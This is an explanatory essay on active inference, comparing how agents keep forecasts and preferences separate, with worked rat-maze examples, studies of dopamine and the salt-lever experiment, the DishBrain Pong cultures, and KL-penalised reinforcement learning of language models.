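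Now suppose a light at the end of the left arm shows which of two equally likely mazes the rat will be in tomorrow. If the light is always right, the rat learns one bit from it, which is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If it is right only 80% of the time, the rat learns about 0.19 nats.

With the reliable light, the score for going left falls from 1.86 to 1.17. The score for going right is still lower, at 0.98, and the rat picks the lower score, so it goes right. But if the chance of food on the right were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the score for going right would be 1.42, and the rat would go left to see the light even though it was less likely to eat there.

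The preferences therefore determine how much food is worth relative to information. Certain food is better than certain hunger by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2 nats, which is slightly more than the information from three reliable lights. If the preferences were 0.99 and 0.01, the difference would be 4.6 nats, or more than six lights. So the 0.9 measures how much the rat cares about food, although it has the form of a probability.

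### The rat's two numbers

The rat prefers food with a probability of 0.9 and predicts it with a probability of 0.6. The calculation uses both numbers, so the difference between them isn't a mistake, and the rat doesn't need to change either one to make them match. Its forecast for the whole trial, which allows for the chance that it will go left, is also well below 0.9, at about 0.48.

Taking one away shows why it needs both. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) gives a version of the formula in which the probability of an outcome depends on the plan itself, and notes that active inference then favours observations that are both informative and predictable. If we replace the rat's preferences with its own forecasts, the first term becomes 0.50 on the left and 0.67 on the right. The rat now goes left because it can predict the lack of food there more confidently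 than it can predict anything on the right, just as an agent that only avoided surprise would stay in a small dark room.

According to Bruineberg and colleagues, expected free energy solves the dark room problem elegantly. The rat example shows that this is true only if the preferences differ from the forecasts. Bruineberg and colleagues also find that an agent without preferences reaches its lowest free energy by modeling its surroundings accurately, while an agent with preferences must also get what it prefers.

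A pre-trained LLM chooses its words from forecasts alone. If it had been trained on records of such rats, it might represent their liking for food internally, since that would help it predict their behavior. But next-token training gives it no separate 0.9 to use when the sampler picks its next word.

### Whether the preferences are desires

Junker and colleagues call the newer theory "preference predictive processing" and argue that it contains desires. They call such a theory "Humean", after the philosopher David Hume. On the Humean view, explaining why someone pursues a goal requires both a belief and a desire, and a belief can't motivate anyone by itself.

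They base this on how programmers normally build these agents. Table A holds the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Table B holds the probability that a given action will lead from one state to another. A separate table, C, holds the preferences. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere and stores this in A. Its preference for red, in C, stays the same and still affects what it does.

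This preference is a desire by Michael Smith's test, because it survives the discovery that nothing is red and disposes the agent to go wherever red is most likely. A table of numbers wouldn't be enough on theories that also require a desire to involve pleasure or attention to what one wants. Junker and colleagues don't commit to any theory of desire, and claim only that C plays the part that desires play in explaining action.

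Some of the theory's developers describe C differently. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write that an agent's preference is simply a belief about what it will do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is this field's technical term for any probability distribution. Calling C a belief in that sense doesn't imply that it ought to change to match the world.

The mathematics supports them here. Da Costa and colleagues show how to turn any reward *R* into a preference by making the preference for each state proportional to exp(β*R*), where β measures how strongly rewards motivate the agent. If food has a reward of 1 and no food has 0, a β of about 2.2 gives the rat's 0.9 and 0.1. The same method could turn someone's liking for three flavours of ice cream into three numbers that add up to 1, but these wouldn't show what the person expected to find at the kiosk.

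Junker and colleagues report that Ryan Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer reached a similar conclusion in 2022. They identified terms in the mathematics of expected free energy that play the same role as desires in everyday explanations of behaviour. Junker and colleagues are more interested in scientific and philosophical theories of action, and in how an agent could learn what to value.

Millidge and colleagues came to a related view for a practical reason. They question how an agent could accurately work out where it is or what will happen next if its only model of the world were biased towards what it wants to happen. They propose a score that compares two models, an accurate one and a temporary copy biased towards the agent's preferences. They add that the scheme can also be read as a single accurate model plus a description of what the agent desires. On either reading, the agent needs a forecast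 that its preferences haven't distorted.

Separate preferences also make conflict easier to describe. For example, a woman on a diet who has only optimistic priors must firmly predict that she won't eat the cake in front of her. With expected free energy, she can recognise that eating it would satisfy some of her preferences and still choose a plan that fits her diet.

In 2020, Yon and colleagues noted that some newer models had separate predictions about the world and about the actions an agent might take. They wrote that it was tempting to treat the first as beliefs and the second as desires, but that no theorist had yet done so. Junker and colleagues treat preferred outcomes, not predictions about actions, as the desires.

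This doesn't show whether a brain has anything like C, but it does mean that someone who uses expected free energy to explain how people choose can't also claim to have explained desire away. The idea that the body moves by fulfilling predictions could still be true. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* distinguishes this idea from choosing plans by expected free energy, and uses the name "active inference" only for the latter. The woman's brain might use preferences to decide on the ice cream and then move her legs by firmly predicting each step.

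### Learning what to prefer

Preferences change, so the theory should explain how. Programmers normally set the preferences, C, by hand, and there are standard rules for updating A and B but few for C. Junker and colleagues discuss an exception, a 2021 proposal by Sajid and colleagues in which an agent learns its preferences the same way it learns about the world. It counts what it observes and comes to prefer whatever it observes most often.

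Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for reaching a goal and 1 for hitting an obstacle. It then reaches the goal 10 times and hits an obstacle 30 times. In a simple version of the rule, its preferences are now 11/42 (about 0.26) for the goal and 31/42 (about 0.74) for obstacles. It will therefore start to seek out obstacles. Sajid and colleagues found this effect in their own simulations and acknowledge that the rule can lead to poor strategies.

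Junker and colleagues give the example of a visitor to an Italian village with one restaurant, who at first orders at random and keeps a tally of what he eats. By chance he has spaghetti slightly more often than anything else. This makes him a little more likely to order it, which adds to the tally, and in the end he eats nothing else. Most people would decide whether they liked spaghetti from the taste of one mouthful, and they might get tired of it later.

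Klein's problem arises here too, because if the same evidence changes both forecasts and preferences by the same rule, they will tend to converge, and the agent can no longer expect one thing while preferring another. The agent needs a different rule for C, one that responds to how good an outcome was. Reinforcement learning already has such rules, and Junker and colleagues think the only obstacle to using them in the newer theory is the ambition to explain everything by prediction.

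People come to like some things through familiarity, so counting may be part of the explanation. But it can't be the whole explanation if a single bad oyster can put someone off oysters.

### How the score compares with reward

If preferences serve as rewards, we might expect an active inference agent to behave just like one that maximises reward. Da Costa and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming that the agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding.

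They begin with an agent that always sees which state it is in. For this agent, expected free energy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The rat's scores would be 1.36 on the left and 0.31 on the right, so it would still go right. But suppose there were two more arms, one with food 90% of the time and one with food every time. The rat would choose the 90% arm, which matches its preferences perfectly and scores 0, over the arm that always has food, which scores 0.11.

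This happens because the agent tries to match its preferences rather than to get as much as it can. The anomaly shrinks as β grows and food takes up nearly all of the preference. In the limit of infinite β, the agent maximises reward. If several plans earn the same reward, it picks the one that leaves the most future states open.

Even in that limit, the standard scheme is guaranteed to choose the best action only when planning a single step ahead. Suppose a rat must choose between two doors. One leads to a room where a light shows which of two boxes contains food, and the other leads to a room where the rat will find food with probability 0.6. The best plan is to go to the room with the light and then open the box it indicates, which always yields food. But the standard scheme only scores fixed sequences of actions. Going to the light and then opening the left box yields food half the time,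 as does going to the light and then opening the right box, so a rat following this scheme chooses the other door. A newer scheme called sophisticated inference corrects this by working backwards from the end, assuming at each step that the agent will make the best choice given what it has seen by then.

Da Costa and colleagues also ask which kind of agent people resemble. Experiments suggest that people don't only seek reward, since they explore and keep their options open. But exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so this behaviour doesn't show whether people value information for its own sake.

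The rat went to see the light because the formula rewards gaining information. Proponents often present this as an advantage, since curiosity seems to follow from minimising free energy without being added by hand. Millidge and colleagues dispute this. They argue that the most direct way to extend free energy into the future gives a different quantity, and that expected free energy is this quantity minus the expected information gain. For the rat, that quantity would be 1.17 + 0.69 = 1.86 on the left, the same as before we added the light, so the light would no longer attract it. They also argue that an agent using this quantity would try to explore as little as possible.

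They conclude that the free energy principle doesn't single out expected free energy as the score to use, but not that it is a bad score. On their analysis, the formula includes curiosity because its designers put it there, much as engineers add a bonus for exploring to a reward.

### Byrnes's objections and Leventov's replies

Byrnes criticizes the principle itself in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. He calls it a tautology, because it is true by definition of anything that holds itself together, and he notes that some proponents agree. Tautologies can be useful. Physicists can hardly avoid using Noether's theorem, which connects every symmetry in the laws of physics to a conserved quantity and is also a tautology in his sense. But he has yet to find a claim about how the brain works that is easier to understand with the free energy principle than without it.

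He adds that the principle can't establish facts about particular organisms. A very simple organism whose surroundings never vary would have no reason to learn a model of them, but the principle would apply to it as much as to any other. So anyone who uses the principle to show that living things learn needs a further assumption.

Leventov, who also writes about AI safety, answered Byrnes section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He accepts the comparison with Noether's theorem. He thinks the principle is valuable because it is so general, for instance when discussing future AI systems whose design nobody yet knows. He also cites an experiment on neurons in a dish that he thinks would be hard to explain without the principle.

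Leventov concedes that the free energy principle doesn't seem to be a theory of agency by itself, because it only covers what a thing's internal states imply about its surroundings at the same time. Active inference adds preferences about the future, and he thinks it more coherent to say that the principle inspired this addition than that the addition follows from it. If so, we can't use the principle to prove that preferences are predictions. Junker and colleagues make a similar point about one reading of the principle, on which it means only that we can describe things as if they minimised free energy. We could describe a rock, an oil drop and a person this way without settling whether the person has desires.

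Byrnes objects that calling a thermostat's behaviour "prediction" makes thermostats harder to understand. He suggests quizzing people on what happens if the thermostat's spring is a bit sticky, if the heater only comes on when two thermostats both call for it, or if the heater can only come on once an hour. He says people who think of a thermostat as a feedback device would find these questions easy, while people who think of it as predicting a constant temperature would struggle.

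Leventov replies that thinking in terms of feedback suits designed devices but is much less complete for brains and neural networks, which grow or learn. He also complains that Byrnes never defines the difference between explicit and implicit predictions. But Byrnes says that a real prediction, such as a weather forecast, is meant to match a later signal. The rat's 0.6 fits this description because finding food or not finding it corrects the number, but its 0.9 doesn't unless the rat learns its preferences by counting.

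They also disagree about how to describe a lizard that moves to warm places when it is cold and to cool places when it is hot. Byrnes supposes that the lizard learns this from a reward that depends on temperature, and sees no benefit in saying instead that it predicts a constant body temperature. Leventov answers that neither description is inherently the normal one, and that scientists should find out which algorithm better predicts the lizard's behaviour. He prefers active inference because it is more general and includes reinforcement learning as a limiting case.

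Leventov is right that evidence should decide. Generality is a weaker argument, because a theory that can describe any reward-seeking animal predicts nothing about a particular animal until someone specifies its preferences. A commenter asked him why a goal shouldn't simply be a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Leventov replied that real goals are almost never sharp, and that this leads back to a probability distribution. But a utility function can also be graded, and the formula with exp(β*R*) turns one into the distribution he describes. He also says that a "belief" in active inference is just a technical term for a probability distribution, so his claim that goals are beliefs about the future differs little from Junker and colleagues' claim that they are desires.

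Leventov also responds to Byrnes's point that the brain finds out the right answer after a failed prediction but not after a failed action. He says that the same brain predicts and acts, so it makes sense to study how the two processes work together, and that perception exists to guide action. Both points seem true, but a rat that goes right and finds no food still doesn't learn whether there was food on the left.

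Expected free energy partly explains wanting in terms of expecting. A rat could learn a good model of the maze entirely by prediction, then use it to compare the two arms without trying both. But the right arm is the better choice only because of the 0.9, and the rat couldn't have learned that number just by predicting the maze accurately.

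## Experiments that separate wanting from expecting

The rat in the maze used two numbers, a forecast of how likely it was to find food and a preference for finding it. If brains also keep forecasts and preferences separate, researchers should be able to change what an animal wants without changing what it expects. Most of the relevant experiments involve dopamine, the chemical messenger that seems to signal how well a young finch has sung. Theorists disagree about whether dopamine signals a mistaken forecast, sets how decisively an animal acts on its forecasts, or makes things attractive.

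### Dopamine as error or as precision

In the best-known theory, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague set out in 1997, dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. As *The Dopamine Prediction Error* explains, a reward that is better than expected raises the value of the cue that came before it, and a reward that is worse than expected lowers it. In the simplest version,

δ = *r* − *V*, and then *V* ← *V* + αδ

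where *r* is the reward, *V* is the value of the cue, δ is the error and α is a learning rate.

Suppose an animal hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice worth 1. It expects nothing at first, and the learning rate α is 0.5. On the third trial, the experimenter withholds the juice.

| Trial | Signal at the tone | Juice | Signal when the juice is due | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
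| 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | +0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.375 |

Over the trials, the signal moves from the juice to the tone. The animal can't tell when the tone will sound, so the tone is an unexpected sign of reward and produces a signal equal to the reward it predicts. If the juice doesn't come, the signal dips. Recordings of dopamine neurons show the same pattern.

FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, explain these recordings differently, proposing that dopamine carries the precision of an animal's beliefs about what to do. In their model, the probability of each plan is proportional to exp(−γ*D*), where γ is the precision and *D* is how far the plan's predicted outcomes are from the preferred ones. For the rat in the maze, *D* was 1.36 on the left and 0.31 on the right. With the same forecasts and preferences,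 the rat goes right with a probability of 0.53 when the precision is 0.1, 0.74 when it is 1, and 0.99 when it is 4.

In this model, precision rises when an observation makes the available plans look better and falls when it makes them look worse. Unexpected juice and a tone that predicts juice therefore both raise it. In the simulations, the signal moved from the reward to the cue and dipped when an expected reward didn't come, much as a reward prediction error would.

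The two theories make different predictions about what an animal can learn with very little dopamine. If dopamine carries the error that drives learning, the animal should learn very little from reward. On the precision account, it should learn normally but use what it learns poorly. FitzGerald and colleagues held the precision at 0.1 for 32 simulated trials, and the agent seemed to learn nothing. When they let the precision vary again, the agent immediately did about as well as one that had never been impaired. They cite many studies of people and animals in which low dopamine harmed performance more than learning, and one possible exception.

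Both theories can explain why artificially stimulating dopamine neurons creates a preference, but they do so differently. If dopamine carries an error signal, stimulation would teach the animal directly. In FitzGerald and colleagues' model, an agent whose precision is suddenly very high after a loss infers that it must have won, and learns from the imaginary win. Their simulated agent came to prefer an action that was never rewarded over one that was rewarded half the time. The simulation reproduces a result that was already known, so it doesn't show that stimulated animals have this false belief.

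*The phantastic organ* suggests a sharper test. If dopamine carries precision, it should respond to information that helps an animal choose, even when the information brings no reward. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* reports that activity in a dopamine-rich region followed the model's precision in a task where people could accept an offer or hold out for a better one. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) measured dopamine in rats that were learning to predict cues with no value. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors about both these cues and reward. This counts against the idea that dopamine signals only errors about reward, but it doesn't clearly favour precision either, since the neutral cues gave the rats nothing to choose between.

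### The lever that rats suddenly wanted

In a third theory, dopamine is closer to wanting itself. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues "incentive salience", which makes them attractive and hard to ignore. They concluded that dopamine systems produce neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning about it. Researchers who accept this theory usually put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience, because incentive salience need not be a conscious desire.

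Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, tested whether an animal can want something that it has only ever found disgusting. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the 1998 paper.) They trained 12 rats as follows:

1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater. A different lever came before sugar solution, and a third came before nothing.
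2. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. They approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.
3. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt. Laboratory rats get plenty of salt in their food, so these rats had never been in that state before.
4. The next day, the levers appeared again, but no solution followed.

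When the salt lever first appeared after the injections, the rats were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it within seconds. They pressed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever, which they already liked, or in the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections hadn't simply made them more active or fonder of levers in general. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a metal lever as attractive.

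When the rats tasted the salt again later that day, they made about 40 times as many of the tongue and paw movements that indicate pleasure as they had on any previous day. Five days after that, when their bodies had enough salt, the lever had lost most of its attraction.

A learned expectation of disgust can't explain the first approach. Suppose training had given the lever a value of −1. The error rule changes this value only after a new outcome, and there had been none, so the value should still have been −1 when the lever came out of the wall. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a salty taste now worth +1, the value would rise to 0 after one taste and 0.5 after two. The rats should have needed at least two pleasant tastes before they approached the lever, but they approached it before they had any.

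They did remember correctly that the lever signaled salt. That expectation was the same on both days, but their response to it reversed. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes a similar result with drinks. Rats that had learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt sought out that taste the first time they lacked salt, even though the drink no longer contained any.

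Robinson and Berridge explain the reversal by adding the animal's current state to the learned value. Leaving out later rewards, their formula is

"wanting" = *r* + log κ

where *r* is now the value learned in training and κ depends on the state of the brain and body. If the state is the same as in training, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the lever keeps its value of −1. If κ rises to 7.4, its natural logarithm is about 2 and the lever is worth +1. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't predict its size, since nobody measured κ independently. κ must also apply only to salt, or the useless third lever would have become attractive too.

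The idea behind the formula dates to the 1980s when, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested that a cue for food interacts with hunger much as food itself does. Hunger makes food taste better, and Toates proposed that it also makes the sight or smell of something associated with food more compelling.

### Preferences that depend on the body

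An active inference modeller could reply that the rats' preferences depend on the state of their bodies. Suppose a rat's preferences give a salty taste a probability of 0.1 when it has enough salt and 0.9 when it doesn't. If the rat becomes short of salt overnight, it learns nothing new about the lever and still expects the same taste from it, but the surprisal of that taste under its preferences, −ln *p*, falls from 2.3 to 0.1.

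The modeller could even derive the change from a fixed preference, such as one for a normal level of sodium in the blood. The rat would then need to expect a salty taste to restore that level. This expectation would have to be innate, because the rat had never been short of sodium and so had never experienced salt correcting a shortage.

FitzGerald and colleagues claim that their model can explain dopamine responses when an animal's bodily state changes between learning and testing, citing Robinson and Berridge. But their simulations use a fixed list of preferences and never change the agent's bodily state. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* may be a better starting point, because it connects bodily regulation and choice in one hierarchy, where dopamine balances the weight given to each level.

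Reinforcement learning theories can be repaired in the same way. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a model of the basal ganglia in which the value of salt depends on how much the animal needs it, so the value can change without relearning. The salt experiment therefore refutes theories in which a cue carries a fixed value from past experience, but it is compatible with theories in which rewards or preferences change with the body's state.

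Neither repaired theory easily explains why the rats gnawed the lever. During training the salt went into the rat's mouth whatever the rat did, so touching the lever had never produced any. An agent that compares plans by their likely outcomes would have no reason to gnaw the lever, however much it preferred salt, because it could wait for the salt on the other side of the cage. The rats behaved as if the lever itself had become desirable, as the theory of incentive salience predicts.

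Robinson and Berridge also mention earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not take actions that would have got them salt until they had tasted it while deprived. If lack of salt changed a central list of preferences, a rat that knew how to get salt should have done so at once. In other experiments, rats immediately pressed more on a lever paired with salt. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the results differed because this lever also served as a distinctive cue for the salt. If they are right, bodily need changes how strongly particular cues attract the animal before it changes the animal's plans.

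### Wanting without expected pleasure

The salt experiment shows that wanting can differ from remembered pleasure, but not that it can differ from the pleasure an animal expects now. When the lever appeared during the test, over 80% of the rats made some of the mouth movements that usually accompany a pleasant taste. They may have approached the lever because they expected the salt to taste good this time.

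Berridge and Aldridge use a distinction between four kinds of utility that makes it easier to say what would count as a real separation. Suppose a former smoker sees somebody light a cigarette:

- Remembered utility is how good she recalls her last cigarette being.
- Predicted utility is how good she thinks this one would be.
- Experienced utility is how good it is if she smokes it.
- Decision utility is how strongly she is drawn to smoke it.

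In most theories of choice, decision utility follows from predicted utility. Berridge and Aldridge argue that a cue can trigger a craving by raising decision utility specifically, because the mesolimbic system, which includes many of the brain's dopamine neurons, amplifies it.

Experiments that deplete dopamine give some support to separating wanting from expecting. Berridge and Robinson concluded from such experiments that rats need dopamine to be motivated by a reward, but not to enjoy it or learn about it. But this shows wanting falling while liking stays the same. A case where wanting rises and expected pleasure doesn't would be a bigger problem for the claim that wanting is a kind of expecting.

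Wanting and expecting seem to separate in addiction. Yon and colleagues cite research in which people felt strongly compelled to take a drug they expected to be unrewarding. They also mention obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which people can have a powerful urge to do something they believe will have no effect. Robinson and Berridge favour the theory that addiction makes the mesolimbic system react more strongly to drug cues, so that craving can exceed any pleasure the drug has given in the past. The rival view, which they quote from a 2012 paper by Roy Wise, is that past reinforcement establishes the craving. The salt experiment shows that at least one craving doesn't arise that way, but applying that result to drugs is an analogy, because the rats lacked something their bodies needed and a person craving cocaine doesn't lack cocaine in any similar sense.

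Even a clear case of addiction would refute only part of the idea that wanting is expecting, by showing that wanting a drug isn't the same as expecting to enjoy it. Someone who takes the optimistic-prior view could say that the addict firmly expects to *take* the drug, and that this expectation drives her to take it whether or not she expects any pleasure. But this explanation doesn't fit some familiar cases well. A smoker on a ten-hour flight may crave a cigarette the whole way, even though she knows she won't have one until she lands.

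Findings in rats may not apply to human desire. Researchers infer a rat's "wanting" from approach and gnawing, and its "liking" from movements of its tongue and paws, whereas people with addictions describe their expectations in words. These may be measures of different things. People also want things, such as to finish a degree, for years with nothing in view to remind them. Anselme and Robinson (2015), in *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness*, observe that most behaviour seems to aim at goals and pleasure, which suggests conscious control. A rat that rushes to a lever can look just as purposeful, although the lever does nothing for it.

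Dopamine's role in the salt experiment is also less certain than the theory implies. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found signs of much greater activity in several parts of the mesolimbic system when the lever and the salt deficiency came together, but they didn't block dopamine to see whether the attraction disappeared. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of the midbrain's dopamine neurons, did not change rats' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. Switching off the nucleus accumbens reduced their motivation for salt. The region therefore seems to matter for wanting salt, though the wanting may not depend on dopamine there.

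### Learning to predict one's own actions

The theories so far connect dopamine with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that reflects how unexpected the animal's own action is and seems unrelated to reward.

In a task used by Greenstreet and colleagues, a mouse pokes its nose into a central port and hears half a second of overlapping tones. If most are high, it can get water from a port on one side, and if most are low, from a port on the other. The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum, a region that helps to select actions. In the ventral striatum, dopamine behaved like a reward prediction error. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, it hardly responded to the water but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the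 recording site.

They propose that the tail receives an action prediction error:

δₐ = *a* − *A*(*s*), and then *A*(*s*) ← *A*(*s*) + εδₐ

Here *a* is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others, *A*(*s*) is how strongly the mouse predicts each action in situation *s*, and ε is a learning rate. Suppose a mouse hears a high tone three times and turns left each time. If its prediction of a left turn starts at 0 and ε is 0.5, the errors are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the prediction rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. These numbers would be the same whether or not the turns led to water.

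Several results fit this formula better than they fit a signal for movement alone. The dopamine response to a turn shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and angle of turning didn't account for this. The response was also smaller if the mouse had made the same turn after the same sound on the previous trial. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same turn produced a larger response. Making the reward bigger or smaller than usual didn't significantly change the response.

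They then used light to release dopamine in the tail as mice chose a side. Over a session, the mice became more likely to choose the stimulated action after that kind of sound. The stimulation didn't make them choose the action on the same trial, so it seems to have worked by teaching them. It also didn't seem pleasant or unpleasant, since the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. Without stimulation, a larger natural dopamine response made the mouse more likely to repeat its choice on the next trial and to take a more similar path to the port.

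This rule resembles the training of an LLM. The step on "mat" raised the logit of the observed token by 1 minus its probability, and this rule strengthens the observed action by 1 minus the prediction for that action. But the LLM learned from somebody else's sentence, whereas the mouse learns from what it has just done, in effect cloning its own behaviour. Training on "mat" also lowered the logits of "floor" and "moon", while Greenstreet and colleagues' model ignores negative errors, so turning left doesn't directly weaken the tendency to turn right.

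Self-imitation alone can't teach a mouse which side gives water. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a mouse that learned only this way, it kept choosing sides at random, because it was learning to predict its own random choices. An LLM trained on its own unselected output would have the same problem, because its probabilities would not change on average. A simulated mouse with a reward-based system learned the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. Reward first made the correct turn more common, and self-imitation then strengthened whatever had become common.

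Real mice seem to go through a similar sequence. Inactivating neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training, and began to affect choices consistently once the mice were getting more than about 65% of trials right. In experts, inactivating the tail impaired performance. Mice with damage to the tail, or without its dopamine supply, learned more slowly and never got as good as intact mice.

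Greenstreet and colleagues' results are consistent with Steven Byrnes's view that behaviour comes ultimately from reward, because the mice first made the correct turns to get water. They don't support the stronger claim that reward strengthens every learned action. After enough repetition, a mouse's prediction of its own turn also helps to produce the turn, much as an LLM's prediction of a word helps to produce the word, and each turn strengthens the prediction. This would explain why a habit can continue after the reason for it is gone.

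The signal's purpose is still somewhat uncertain. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail of the striatum responds to threats such as a puff of air, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in the same region of their own mice. They suggest two groups of dopamine neurons may carry the threat signal and the action prediction error separately. They also think movement-related dopamine elsewhere in the striatum may be action prediction error, but they tested only the tail in this experiment.

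### Neurons that played Pong

A finch, a rat and a mouse all have some built-in source of reward. In *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, Leventov supports the principle by citing an experiment on neurons in a dish, which had no body and received no food, water or dopamine treatment as a reward. In that experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), including Karl Friston, grew brain cells on a chip covered in electrodes and connected them to a simple version of Pong, the video game in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. They called the system DishBrain.

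Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells. According to *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of the work, each had about a million cells. Eight electrodes stimulated the culture in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and activity in others moved it down. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes delivered the same brief, regular pulse. If it missed, the culture got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid surprise, they should learn to hit the ball.

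The experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the next fifteen over 399 sessions, including control sessions. The average rally got longer for both mouse and human cells, but not for chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, or a paddle that moved at random. In the later period, both the mouse and human cells outperformed all the controls.

The paper's test statistics were *t* = 6.15 over 101 mouse-cell sessions and *t* = 10.44 over 138 human-cell sessions. If each test compared early and late play within sessions, dividing *t* by the square root of the number of sessions gives improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. These effects are sizable, but the figures probably make them look more reliable than they are, because the sessions came from only 9 mouse cultures and 11 human ones, and repeated sessions with one culture aren't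 independent. The human cells also began by playing worse than the empty chips, so part of their improvement only brought them up to the empty chips' level.

A second experiment varied the feedback. Some cultures got the usual stimulation, some got silence after a miss, and for others the ball bounced and kept moving. Only those with the usual feedback improved significantly during a session. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the feedback and not just on the information about the ball.

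The silent condition is hard for the theory to explain, though, because silence is as predictable as a dark room. If the cells only avoided unpredictable input, a miss followed by silence should have given them little to avoid, apart from the ball's random restart. Yet by the later period these cultures were outperforming the ones that got no feedback. Kagan and colleagues estimated the cells' "surprise" from how disordered their activity was, and found that it rose even more after silence than after random stimulation. On that measure silence was surprising, so we can't tell from how predictable feedback is whether it will surprise the cells.

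One simpler explanation than the free energy principle is that four seconds of random stimulation might disturb whatever pattern of activity had just led to a miss, while a brief regular pulse leaves a successful pattern alone. The cultures would then drift towards patterns that hit the ball, without predicting where it was going or preferring one outcome to another. One could equally call the random stimulation a punishment and describe the cells as learning from a score. In all of these descriptions, the researchers set the cells' goal by choosing which event led to the random stimulation. If they had delivered it after hits instead, the same theory would predict that the cultures would learn to miss.

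Kagan and colleagues also define the "sentience" in their title as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require any feeling. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, a later paper, compares how quickly the cultures and deep reinforcement learning algorithms learn, using the same DishBrain system and the same two sources of cells. That comparison can't show whether the cells avoid surprise or respond to punishment. Testing the simpler explanation would require a condition in which the stimulation after a miss was just as disruptive to the cells' activity but entirely predictable.

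## What reinforcement learning adds to a model trained by imitation

An LLM trained on its own answers, without any selection among them, would learn nothing on average. Reinforcement learning adds selection by making higher-scoring answers more likely.

In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training compares each answer's score with the average. Suppose one of eight answers to a maths problem is right and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. The average is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above it and each wrong one is 0.125 below. Training makes the tokens in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences. Some versions rescale the differences first. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

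### A prediction multiplied by a reward

If the only goal is a high average score, the best policy is a strange one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it would produce the highest-scoring text over and over and never write anything else. Perfect rewards and unlimited practice wouldn't prevent this, because the goal gives no credit for variety. Developers have therefore often subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

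*J* = E[*r*(*x*)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here *x* is a whole answer and *r*(*x*) is its reward. π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose a pre-trained model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, the reward for a right answer is 1, and β is 0.2. Without further training, the model has a *J* of 0.01. A model that was always right would get a reward of 1 but a penalty of at least 0.92, so its *J* would be at most 0.08. The highest possible *J* is 0.18, for a model that is right about 60% of the time.

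Korbak and colleagues give the general solution:

π*(*x*) = π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With β at 0.2, exp(1/0.2) is about 148, so the odds of a right answer rise 148 times. Odds of 1 to 99 become 148 to 99, or about 60%. If the chance was originally one in a million, the same multiplication raises it to only about 0.015%.

| Chance of a right answer before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
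|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

A smaller β allows a bigger change, but no β can raise a probability that starts at exactly zero. Answers with the same reward also keep their relative probabilities, so if the original model gave one correct proof twice as often as another, the trained model will too.

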